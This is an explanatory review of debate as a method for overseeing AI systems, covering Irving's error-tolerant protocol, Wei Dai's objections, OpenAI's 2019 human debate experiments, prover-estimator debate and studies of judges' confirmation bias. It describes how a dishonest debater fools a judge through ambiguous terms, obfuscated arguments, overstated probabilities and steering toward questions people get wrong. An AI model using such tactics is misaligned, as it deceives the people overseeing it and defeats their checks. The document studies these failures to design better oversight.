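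Kanwal and Tran propose that designers treat alignment as a problem of controlling how a system influences people's preferences over time. For example, changes in a person's values should be coherent, grounded in knowledge, and endorsed by that person on reflection. This seems a better target than the person's preferences at a single moment, but a system that can change someone's tastes might also be able to change what they endorse on reflection. Designers would then need a way to decide which endorsements to trust.

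### Debate as a compromise

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to find the answer that a very long procedure, M, would reach by asking people questions. This avoids having to state what people value. Theorists model the people as an oracle, H, and write M(H) for the answer M reaches by querying H. To find out whether the diet is good for Ruth, M would repeatedly break the question into smaller ones, put the smallest to people and combine their answers. M is too long to run in full, so two AI debaters argue about what its answer would be.

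1. Suppose M splits every question into ten, and does this six times. It ends up with a million questions that a person can answer. At a minute each, they would take one person about eight years of full-time work.
2. One debater, Alice, claims that the diet is good and states an answer to each of the first ten subquestions.
3. The other debater, Bob, picks an answer that he thinks is wrong. Alice has to defend it by answering the ten subquestions below it.
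4. After six rounds they reach one small question. A person answers it, and Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

If Alice misreports M's conclusion, at least one of her first ten answers must be wrong, because correct answers would combine into the correct conclusion. Likewise, each wrong answer must rest on at least one wrong answer at the level below. If Bob can always find a wrong answer, he will lead her to a small question that she has answered wrongly. If all her answers are right, he can't find an error. So her best strategy is to report M(H) truthfully, and checking her takes a minute. The reasoning fails if Bob knows that an argument has a flaw but can't locate it, as happened in experiments with human debaters.

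*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves results of this kind for debaters with limited computing power. Its protocols can verify any computation that runs in polynomial time (roughly, a manageable number of steps), and the amount of human judgement needed stays constant however long the computation is.

The substitution keeps people's judgements as the standard. It also gives theorists something definite to prove things about, unlike "what is good for Ruth". M(H) can be much better than any one person's opinion because it combines a million small answers.

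But M may be unable to reach some good answers. The 2023 paper notes that a very powerful system might perform computations that have no reasonably short record people could check. For example, a system could correctly recommend a diet because of patterns in millions of medical records, but have no chain of small steps to show. Irving similarly told 80,000 Hours that people often guess an answer first and make up the reasoning afterwards.

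The substitution can also leave out values. Buhl and colleagues outline how a developer might use debate to argue that an AI research agent is safe. They restrict the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and exclude questions that involve value judgements, partly because they expect people to have less systematic bias on the remaining questions. That is a sensible place to start, but it sets aside much of the purpose of value learning. Their argument also limits only how often the system errs. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a day and errs on 0.1% of them makes one bad decision a day, so they need a setting in which a few bad decisions can't do much damage.

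Finally, M(H) treats H as a fixed function, although people's values change. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) observe that existing methods for supervising superhuman systems, such as recursive reward modelling, do not account for this change. They propose training a system to split complex tasks into subtasks that people can still guide. Their proposal assumes that if the solution to every subtask is aligned, the complete solution will be too, a hypothesis they want researchers to test. It could easily fail, just as each dinner in a diet might be fine by itself even though the whole diet contained too much salt.

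### Allowing for a small share of wrong answers

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving writes the human oracle as H : X → ΔY. H takes a question from X and returns a probability distribution over the possible answers Y, because people don't always give the same answer to the same question. For example, H might answer yes with probability 0.8 and no with probability 0.2 when asked whether a dish is too salty.

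Theories of debate usually assume that M(H) is safe, which Irving considers a demanding requirement for M. M can average out random errors by repeating a question, but this doesn't help if most people are wrong about the dish. M would then have to reach its conclusion through other questions, without information about which answers to avoid.

A more realistic starting point is a procedure N that would be safe if people made no errors, or perhaps only random ones. Irving then adds claim G, that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions from some distribution μ. He hopes this claim can meet his three criteria for a useful assumption. Nobody needs to know which questions H gets wrong. If people do know where some of the errors are, he hopes they can deal with those by other means.

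To make N safe under this assumption, he changes the rules of the debate. Alice still argues that a statement is true and Bob that it is false, but Bob now also chooses a classifier R that marks each question 0 or 1. When a person answers a question marked 1, Bob may replace their answer with any answer he likes. The only limit is that R may mark 1 on at most a fraction ε of the questions from μ.

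Suppose Alice defends a false statement and would win because people answer some questions wrongly. If claim G is true, those questions make up at most a fraction ε, so Bob can mark all of them and correct the answers. N then runs on correct answers, and Alice loses. If her statement is true, Bob can also replace correct answers with wrong ones, so she wins only if her argument would survive any set of changes he is allowed to make.

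For example, if μ covers 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 0.003, Bob can overrule three answers. Alice argues that the diet is safe because most of nine separate checks support it.

| Checks that people say support the diet | Left after Bob overrules three | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | Alice wins |
| 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 | Alice wins |
| 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | Bob wins |

With eight favourable answers, at most three can be wrong, so at least five checks really support the diet. With seven, the true number could be four, so Alice loses even if all seven answers are correct. She also always loses when her argument depends on one decisive check.

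The protocol therefore protects against false claims by rejecting some true ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a different protocol with a similar trade-off. That protocol needs arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of their parts don't change the conclusion. If an argument isn't stable, the protocol may fail to confirm a true claim, but an honest opponent can still defeat a false one.

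Irving claims this result only for debaters with unlimited computing power. This matters because, if each question is 100 binary digits long, a complete list of the marks in Bob's classifier would have 2¹⁰⁰ entries. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever the debate reaches a human question, someone asks Cliff whether to reject the answer, then resets him so that he can't adapt to what has happened since. Before the debate continues, the organisers show him a random sample of questions from μ to check that he doesn't reject too often. With ε at 0.001 and a sample of 3,000 questions, a Cliff at the limit would reject about three, and one who rejected 1% would reject about thirty. This check needs no human answers. But Cliff has to work out in advance which questions people get wrong, which may be very hard. Irving would like to build him up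 gradually as the debate proceeds, but isn't sure how.

### Which questions the error rate covers

Claim G refers to a distribution of questions, and Irving points out at least two candidates. One is a natural distribution, such as the questions people ordinarily receive. The other is the distribution of questions that trained debaters choose in order to win.

Suppose ε is 0.001 and people are tested on a million ordinary questions. They answer 1,000 wrongly, so claim G holds. If the debaters steer half of their questions into those 1,000, the error rate in debate is 50%, which is 500 times the rate the developers measured. Irving concludes that a low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't establish safety.

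Bob's power to overrule answers helps only partly. If his limit applies to ordinary questions, he may overrule the answers to any 1,000 of the million, which is just enough to correct every wrong answer if he can identify them all. But he could also overrule 1,000 correct answers, so Alice can lose while defending a true claim if the debate depends on a few unusual questions. If his limit applies to the questions that come up in debates, he may overrule only 0.1% of the answers, even though 50% are wrong. Claim G is then false, and the guarantee no longer applies.

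One advantage of using the debaters' own distribution of questions is that developers can always learn it by watching trained debaters, while they may not know the natural distribution. But further training can change the questions that debaters ask, so an error rate from last month's debates may be out of date. UK AISI lists as an open problem whether a debate protocol could block questions that exploit systematic human bias.

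### Wei Dai's objections

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could verify ε when many of the questions have no known true answers. Irving replied that one could compare ordinary answers with those of better-resourced experts, or set ε by how much error the system can tolerate while still making progress.

Experts can reveal only the errors they don't share. If people answer 3% of questions wrongly and experts correct two thirds of those errors, the measured rate is 2%. Irving adds that the comparison requires knowing μ, which he says is hard. Setting ε by what the system can tolerate may make it too low. If a debate system stops making progress at ε = 0.004, its developers might choose 0.003. If people actually answer 1% of questions wrongly, claim G is false, and the developers couldn't tell this from the system's progress.

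Dai also doubted that many true claims could survive Bob's changes. He imagined replacing the human oracle with one that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop. Alice wants to show that a particular program stops but can't prove it herself. The oracle's answers about that program and closely related ones would be enough to show whether it stops, but these programs are a tiny fraction of all programs. Bob can therefore overrule every relevant answer without coming near his limit.

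Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and asked whether Bob chooses his classifier after seeing the question under debate. He does in the version with Cliff. Irving's reply dealt only with how to set ε, so it left this objection unanswered. The objection would apply to Ruth's diet if the case for the diet depended on five questions about one new ingredient, since Bob could overrule all five.

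Chen and colleagues offer a partial answer. They argue that human judgement is prone to error, so a conclusion that changes when a few human answers change isn't very meaningful. In their view, developers could make many tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Human error is a good reason to distrust fragile conclusions, but it doesn't show that important true claims usually have robust arguments. A majority vote also helps little if everyone asked has the same bias.

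Robustness also determines whether a person can check an AI system's work with little effort when there is only one system instead of two debaters. Chen and colleagues want to avoid debate because it assumes that both systems are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no low-effort method of checking a single system works for every computation that consults an oracle. If the result depends on every answer from the oracle, the person has to check them all.

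Suppose an AI system reports how people would answer a million questions, and the result stays the same as long as no more than 1% of the answers change. If the system falsifies 1% or fewer, the result is still correct. If it falsifies more, asking people 460 of the questions, chosen at random, will expose at least one falsehood with a probability of more than 99%. The protocols in the paper must do more, because later questions can depend on earlier answers. The spot checks only test whether the system reports people's answers accurately, so if people are wrong about more than 1% of the questions, the result can be wrong even if the system passes every check.

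### Protocols that need roughly honest models

Africa and Irving, writing for the research non-profit Resolution, consider protocols that are sound only if the participating models are already roughly honest. A small game shows how this condition can work. Two copies of a model report on a question that no person can judge, and the developers reward agreement. Each copy earns 2 if both are honest, 3 if both give the same impressive falsehood, and nothing if they disagree.

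Suppose each copy is honest with probability p. Honesty earns 2p on average and the falsehood earns 3(1 − p), so honesty earns more when p is above 0.6. If training reinforces whatever earns more, a model that starts honest 70% of the time will become more honest, and one that starts at 50% will become less so. An unconditionally sound protocol would have to make honesty earn more at every value of p. Designers who can rely on a starting value of 0.7 can choose from many more protocols.

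Africa and Irving hope to get this starting point from research on *personas*, the groups of related traits that language models pick up from human text. Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated ways. But in a 2026 experiment they cite, a model improved on 44 of 53 evaluations that differed from its training after researchers added a small amount of training for traits such as honesty. In their view, human data would supply a roughly honest model up to about human level, and protocols in which models help supervise other models would take over from there.

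The assumption of rough honesty has some of the same problems as assumptions about people. Developers can measure p on questions with known answers, but they need it to be high on questions without them. Bowkis and colleagues similarly point out that, for training in general, nobody can directly measure how well good behaviour carries over to tasks that can't be evaluated. Africa and Irving also accept that a superintelligent model can't have the same structure as a human-level one, and that further training might remove the human-level model's structure.

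Even a protocol whose only stable outcomes are honest may not help in practice. Resolution's founding announcement calls a method like debate useless if its safe outcomes exist in theory but training can't reach them. The organisation plans to prove guarantees under assumptions about training that may not strictly hold, then bring actual training as close to those assumptions as it can.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that researchers wouldn't be able to specify a superintelligent system's utility function in time, though he thought "never" was too strong. He hopes an exact target won't be necessary, because a model that starts close enough to good behaviour might correct its remaining faults as it helps to train its successors. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on Irving's post, suggests a similar plan for value learning, in which a roughly aligned system studies human values and human error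 to build a better-aligned successor. People would first have to work out how close to aligned a system must be for this process to converge, and then confirm that theirs is close enough. Dearnaley adds that the process might have more than one possible end point, in which case somebody would have to choose which to aim for.

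## Testing assumptions about judges and debaters by experiment

Nobody has a superhuman debater to experiment on, so researchers can use people instead, with an expert playing the AI system and a layperson playing the human who can't check its work. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI used this setup to find out which assumptions behind debate fail in practice. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues argue in *Writeup* that if you pay a physicist according to how good their answers look to a layperson, you will get lazy and incorrect answers, and that a system trained in the same way would have the same incentive. Rules that fail to get honest answers from the physicist probably won't get them from the system either.

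### Physics problems before a lay judge

Each debate had two people who understood a physics problem. One was honest and defended the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. A judge who didn't know the answer had up to ten minutes to read the debate and choose. The problems came from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts.

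The team first planned to show debates to crowdworkers and compare their accuracy with a baseline. But crowdworkers tended to rush, and even bright, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate didn't reliably find the answer. So the team set a harder target of judges being right more than 90% of the time. They ran debates, looked for tricks that let the dishonest debater win, wrote rules against them and started again. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* lists the problems they found, each of which exposed a false assumption.

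| What the dishonest debater did | Assumption that failed | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored questions and changed the subject | The honest debater can keep attention on the weak point | Each round takes up one disputed claim, and the last round decides the winner |
| Used a phrase with two meanings | A claim means one thing | Debaters can question a copy of their opponent from earlier in the debate |
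| Made true claims that were misleading together | A bad argument contains a false claim | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Kept returning to the same question | The debate will reach something the judge can decide | Choosing where to go next costs points |
| Overstated probabilities | The more accurate debater wins more often | Debaters are scored on their probabilities, not on wins |

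The problem of ambiguity arose when a dishonest debater argued that as air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, its displacement doesn't increase. The debater switched to whichever meaning was safe. Under the new rule, the opponent can ask which meaning was intended, and the answer comes from an earlier copy of the debater that doesn't yet know which part of the argument will be attacked. Human debaters can't be copied, so in one version a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers instead.

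Suppose a statement has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater leads by ln(0.9999/0.98), about 0.02, when the statement is true, and trails by ln(0.02/0.0001), about 5.3, when it is false. On average, the dishonest debater loses by about 0.09.

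### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The improved rules still treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't point out a flaw in it. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could exploit this with an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument that reaches a false conclusion through an error neither debater can locate.

Suppose the dishonest debater wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement, A, that both debaters think has a 50% chance of being true. She then argues that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. One of these two claims must be false, but the opponent doesn't know which. The dishonest debater can split each claim in the same way, using new statements with a 50% chance of being true. After ten rounds, the argument contains 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false. An opponent who challenges a claim at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding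 it.

Factoring large numbers gives another example. A quick test can show that a number has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater can then claim that the number has no factors below some value X and none above X. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but finding out which requires learning something about the factors, and that can be impossibly hard for large numbers.

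Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would fool a careful judge, because the honest and dishonest arguments look so different, but in the physics debates they looked alike. Two honest arguments had about 30 steps each when less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. A judge who rejected every long argument that a single error would invalidate would reject many true conclusions.

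This refuted the assumption that an opponent can find the flaw in any flawed argument. The original proofs about debate guaranteed this by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. Irving credits the experiments with discovering the problem, but Barnes and Christiano write that he and others had raised it in general terms several years earlier. In their account, the experiments newly showed how easily people could produce such arguments in ordinary language.

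The evidence shows that obfuscated arguments exist, but not how common they are. Barnes and Christiano report no success rates, and their examples come from one subject. A reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find any flaw, or robust enough that it is wrong only if it has many flaws. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras built the second condition into a new protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Bob, the estimator, only has to give sensible probabilities instead of finding the flaw in the argument made by Alice, the prover.

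1. Alice, the prover, states an answer, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim under debate is true. Alice gets a small reward if her answer matches a random draw from that probability.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how they depend on one another.
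4. These estimates imply a new probability for the original claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses by the same rule. Bob's score is always the opposite of hers.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process. The possible rewards grow each round, so that catching Bob late in the debate makes up for earlier losses.
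6. In the last round, a person answers the remaining question, and their answer replaces Bob's new estimates.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the claim is certainly false and that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. These figures are consistent, so Alice can't gain by comparing them. If she picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, a person will find it true nine times out of ten, and she gains 0.1 each time. The other time she loses 0.9, so her average gain is zero. It is also zero if she says that 90% is too high. She could expect to gain only if she knew which subclaim was false.

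If all ten subclaims and the main claim are true but Bob gives the same figures, Alice gains 0.1 every time she says that his estimate is too low. Her average score therefore differs between honest and obfuscated arguments, but only slightly. The difference shrinks tenfold with each further level of subclaims, so at three levels it is only 0.001, and developers would need roughly a thousand debates to get a useful training signal.

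The difference is larger if the claim needs only a majority of its ten subclaims to be true. To say the claim is certainly false, Bob now has to give at least one subclaim a probability of 50% or less. If all ten are true, Alice can pick that one and gain at least 0.5. At three levels the difference is 0.125, and about eight debates are enough.

The paper expresses this with a number ρ. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. In the example, ρ is 10 if all ten subclaims are necessary and 2 if a majority is enough. Three other researchers found an error in the original definition that affected the main theorem, and they joined as coauthors for the corrected version of July 2026.

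The protocol replaces the refuted assumption with four others.

- Stability: small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion much.
- Compactness: the argument has few subclaims per round and not too many rounds. The proof's limit on how much work Bob may need grows at least eightfold with every extra subclaim per round.
- Alice's knowledge: she can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up.
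- Similar ability: Bob can draw on the same knowledge as Alice and somewhat more computing power.

Alice needs stability and knowledge of the answers to win with a true claim. Bob can defeat a false claim without either, but he needs ability similar to hers. In a research agenda posted in August 2025, UK AISI described the protocol as untested and listed a trial with human participants among the experiments it wanted.

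### Objections and replies

Barnes admired the mathematics but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always thought the hard part was telling complicated honest arguments from dishonest ones, since anyone can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She also doubted that the protocol solves the examples from the physics debates. The paper largely concedes this, saying that the protocol will reject some true claims even when both debaters know the answer. Its contribution is a proof that Bob can defeat dishonest arguments without doing vastly more work than Alice.

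Another reader pointed out that stability excludes any proof in which every step has to be right. Irving replied that stability is only one requirement, alongside compactness and Alice's knowledge. He said her knowledge is needed because one could otherwise rewrite a problem mathematically so that it had plenty of independent evidence, none of which she could evaluate. For mathematical subclaims, the paper suggests asking debaters for proofs that a computer can check, and keeping debate for vaguer subclaims.

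Another question was whether Alice might hide a flaw she knows about. If she knew which of the ten subclaims was false, she could pick it, say that Bob's 90% was too high and gain 0.9. Irving answered that the protocol is meant for two debaters with the same methods of reasoning, such as copies of one model, and that Bob might also be allowed to see Alice's thoughts. If Alice is stronger than Bob or very different from him, the guarantee fails.

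The hardest objection is that the person in the last round may be biased. Suppose people tend to reject any claim with a negative tone. Alice can then choose subclaims that exploit this, and Bob can't both stay consistent and agree with the person. Irving replied that if people's biases would make it unsafe even to ask them every question in the argument, debate can't reliably fix this, although some protocols may tolerate certain kinds of error. He was particularly concerned about safety research done by AI systems, because people like to believe that a new safety method works.

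### Judges who already trust the system

Experiments on AI assistance suggest that this concern is realistic. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts. In 399 attempts at factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

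Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. If the person uses their own answer when they know it and the model's answer otherwise, they get 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 82%, without catching any of the model's errors on the questions they can't answer. On harder questions, where the person knows only 5% of the answers, they get 71.5%, barely better than the model alone.

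The reanalysis is suggestive but not conclusive, because people may send more messages about harder questions. Bowman and colleagues also used questions about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. On those questions, the number of messages made no difference and prior knowledge couldn't have helped, so the strategy doesn't explain the gains on that task.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who just talked to it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. Those who also saw its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model.

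The main experiment gave participants internet access and more time. The participants were 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability for each answer, saw GPT-4's answer and revised their probabilities. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave their final probabilities. They knew the model was usually but not always right, and its actual accuracy was 75%. Half of them also received questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

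The group with guidance answered 73% of the questions correctly and the group without it 74%, so neither did better than someone would by always accepting GPT-4's answer. The difference was not significant, and the experiment had a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about four questions in 48. Experts reviewed the guidance for the questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of it was likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

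On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes.

Part of the increase could be reasonable. Suppose research would expose one in five of the model's wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. Someone who starts out 75% confident in the answer and finds no contradiction should then move to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8), or about 79%. Every participant saw the model's answer before researching, so the experiment can't separate bias from a sensible conclusion based on a weak search. Either way, 20 minutes of research didn't make people reliable at catching the model's errors. The participants also took the absence of a known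 flaw as a sign that the answer was right, and the 2019 debate rules relied on a similar inference.

Debate itself has done better in some experiments. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes one in which half of New York University's debate team argued about a story before judges who had not read it. The judges were right significantly more often than when they heard from a single adviser, though the speaker notes that the result covers only one domain. Advisers in such studies argue for the wrong answer half the time, so trusting them is no better than guessing. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test with human judges in which any protocol beat the harder baseline of a frontier model that gives its best answer.

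### Designing a test of an assumption

To test an assumption, a researcher needs a prediction that would fail if the assumption were false. Comparing two protocols can show which one performs better without showing whether the assumptions behind either are true.

| Assumption | Possible test |
|---|---|
| An opponent can find a flaw that exists | Hide one known flaw in arguments of different lengths and count how often an equally skilled opponent finds it |
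| Judges' errors are independent | Ask nine judges who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, it will be right only 70% of the time |
| The argument is stable | Change a few of the answers slightly and see whether the verdict changes |
| Judges reject bad arguments for good reasons | Ask which step is wrong and compare their answers with experts' annotations |

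UK AISI asks for experiments on stability with human participants, and for research on whether pooling judgements, or letting judges discuss them first, improves accuracy. It also asks whether judgements should be given more weight when people are more confident. Such weighting would help only if people are less confident when they are wrong. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, but their confidence in its right answers rose more, so confidence still gave some indication of which answers were right.

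The experimenters must know the right answer and why it is right. The OpenAI team had trouble with a question about slinkies because videos showed what happens but nobody could explain it. Several other questions were underspecified, so a different answer was also defensible. The team hoped to fix this by changing the problem setup. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) add in *FindTheFlaws* that studies usually check only whether the judge reached the right verdict. A judge who rejects a bad proof for a mistaken reason may not do as well on the next one. The paper provides solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban in which experts have marked the errors, though it uses them to test AI models, not human judges.

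The judges should reason well but lack the debaters' knowledge. Barnes and Christiano accepted only judges who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

Debaters can steer towards questions that people get wrong, so a test of Irving's assumption about error rates should ideally take its questions from trained debaters. The OpenAI team allowed for this steering by letting the dishonest debater choose which disputed objection to pursue.

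Detecting rare errors requires large samples. If people are wrong on 0.1% of questions, a sample of 3,000 still has about a 5% chance of containing no errors, so 3,000 correct answers in a row would barely support the claim that the error rate is below 0.1%. At 20 minutes each, those answers would take 1,000 hours. The main experiment by Recchia and colleagues collected about 5,000 answers, but to only 48 questions, and GPT-4 was wrong on just 12 of them. These data are useful for studying how people respond to a wrong answer, but not for finding unusual questions that nearly everyone gets wrong.

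People may also behave differently when errors are rare. UK AISI notes that it is hard to keep paying attention when almost everything one checks is fine. An experiment in which a quarter of the answers are wrong may therefore overestimate how well people would catch one error in a thousand. But if an experiment used that lower error rate, 3,000 questions would contain only about three errors.

### From known answers to unknown ones

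All these tests use questions that somebody has already answered, and people may judge such questions unusually well. Suppose judges are right on 95% of the questions with known answers, and these make up half of the questions a system will face. Their overall accuracy could be anywhere from 47.5% to 97.5%, depending on how well they judge the other half. Testing more questions with known answers would make the 95% estimate more precise without narrowing this range much.

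Using laypeople to judge physicists reduces the problem, because the judges don't know the answers. But it shows only that a protocol works across the gap between a layperson and a physicist. Researchers still have to assume that it would work between a physicist and a superhuman system, whose arguments might be much longer. Experiments with current AI debaters don't remove this assumption. Irving told 80,000 Hours that models' accuracy drops sharply after a few turns of debate, whereas people can debate for hours.

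Failures are more informative than successes. People produced obfuscated arguments without special training, so a more capable system could probably produce them too. A stronger opponent might find some of the flaws in these arguments, but designers would be unwise to count on it.

Questions about values are even harder to test. The OpenAI team chose problems with one clearly right answer so that they could score the judges. Researchers could use the same method to test whether judges notice a false claim about nutrition in the argument for Ruth's twenty-year diet. They couldn't score a judgement about whether she would want to live on it, because nobody knows the answer.
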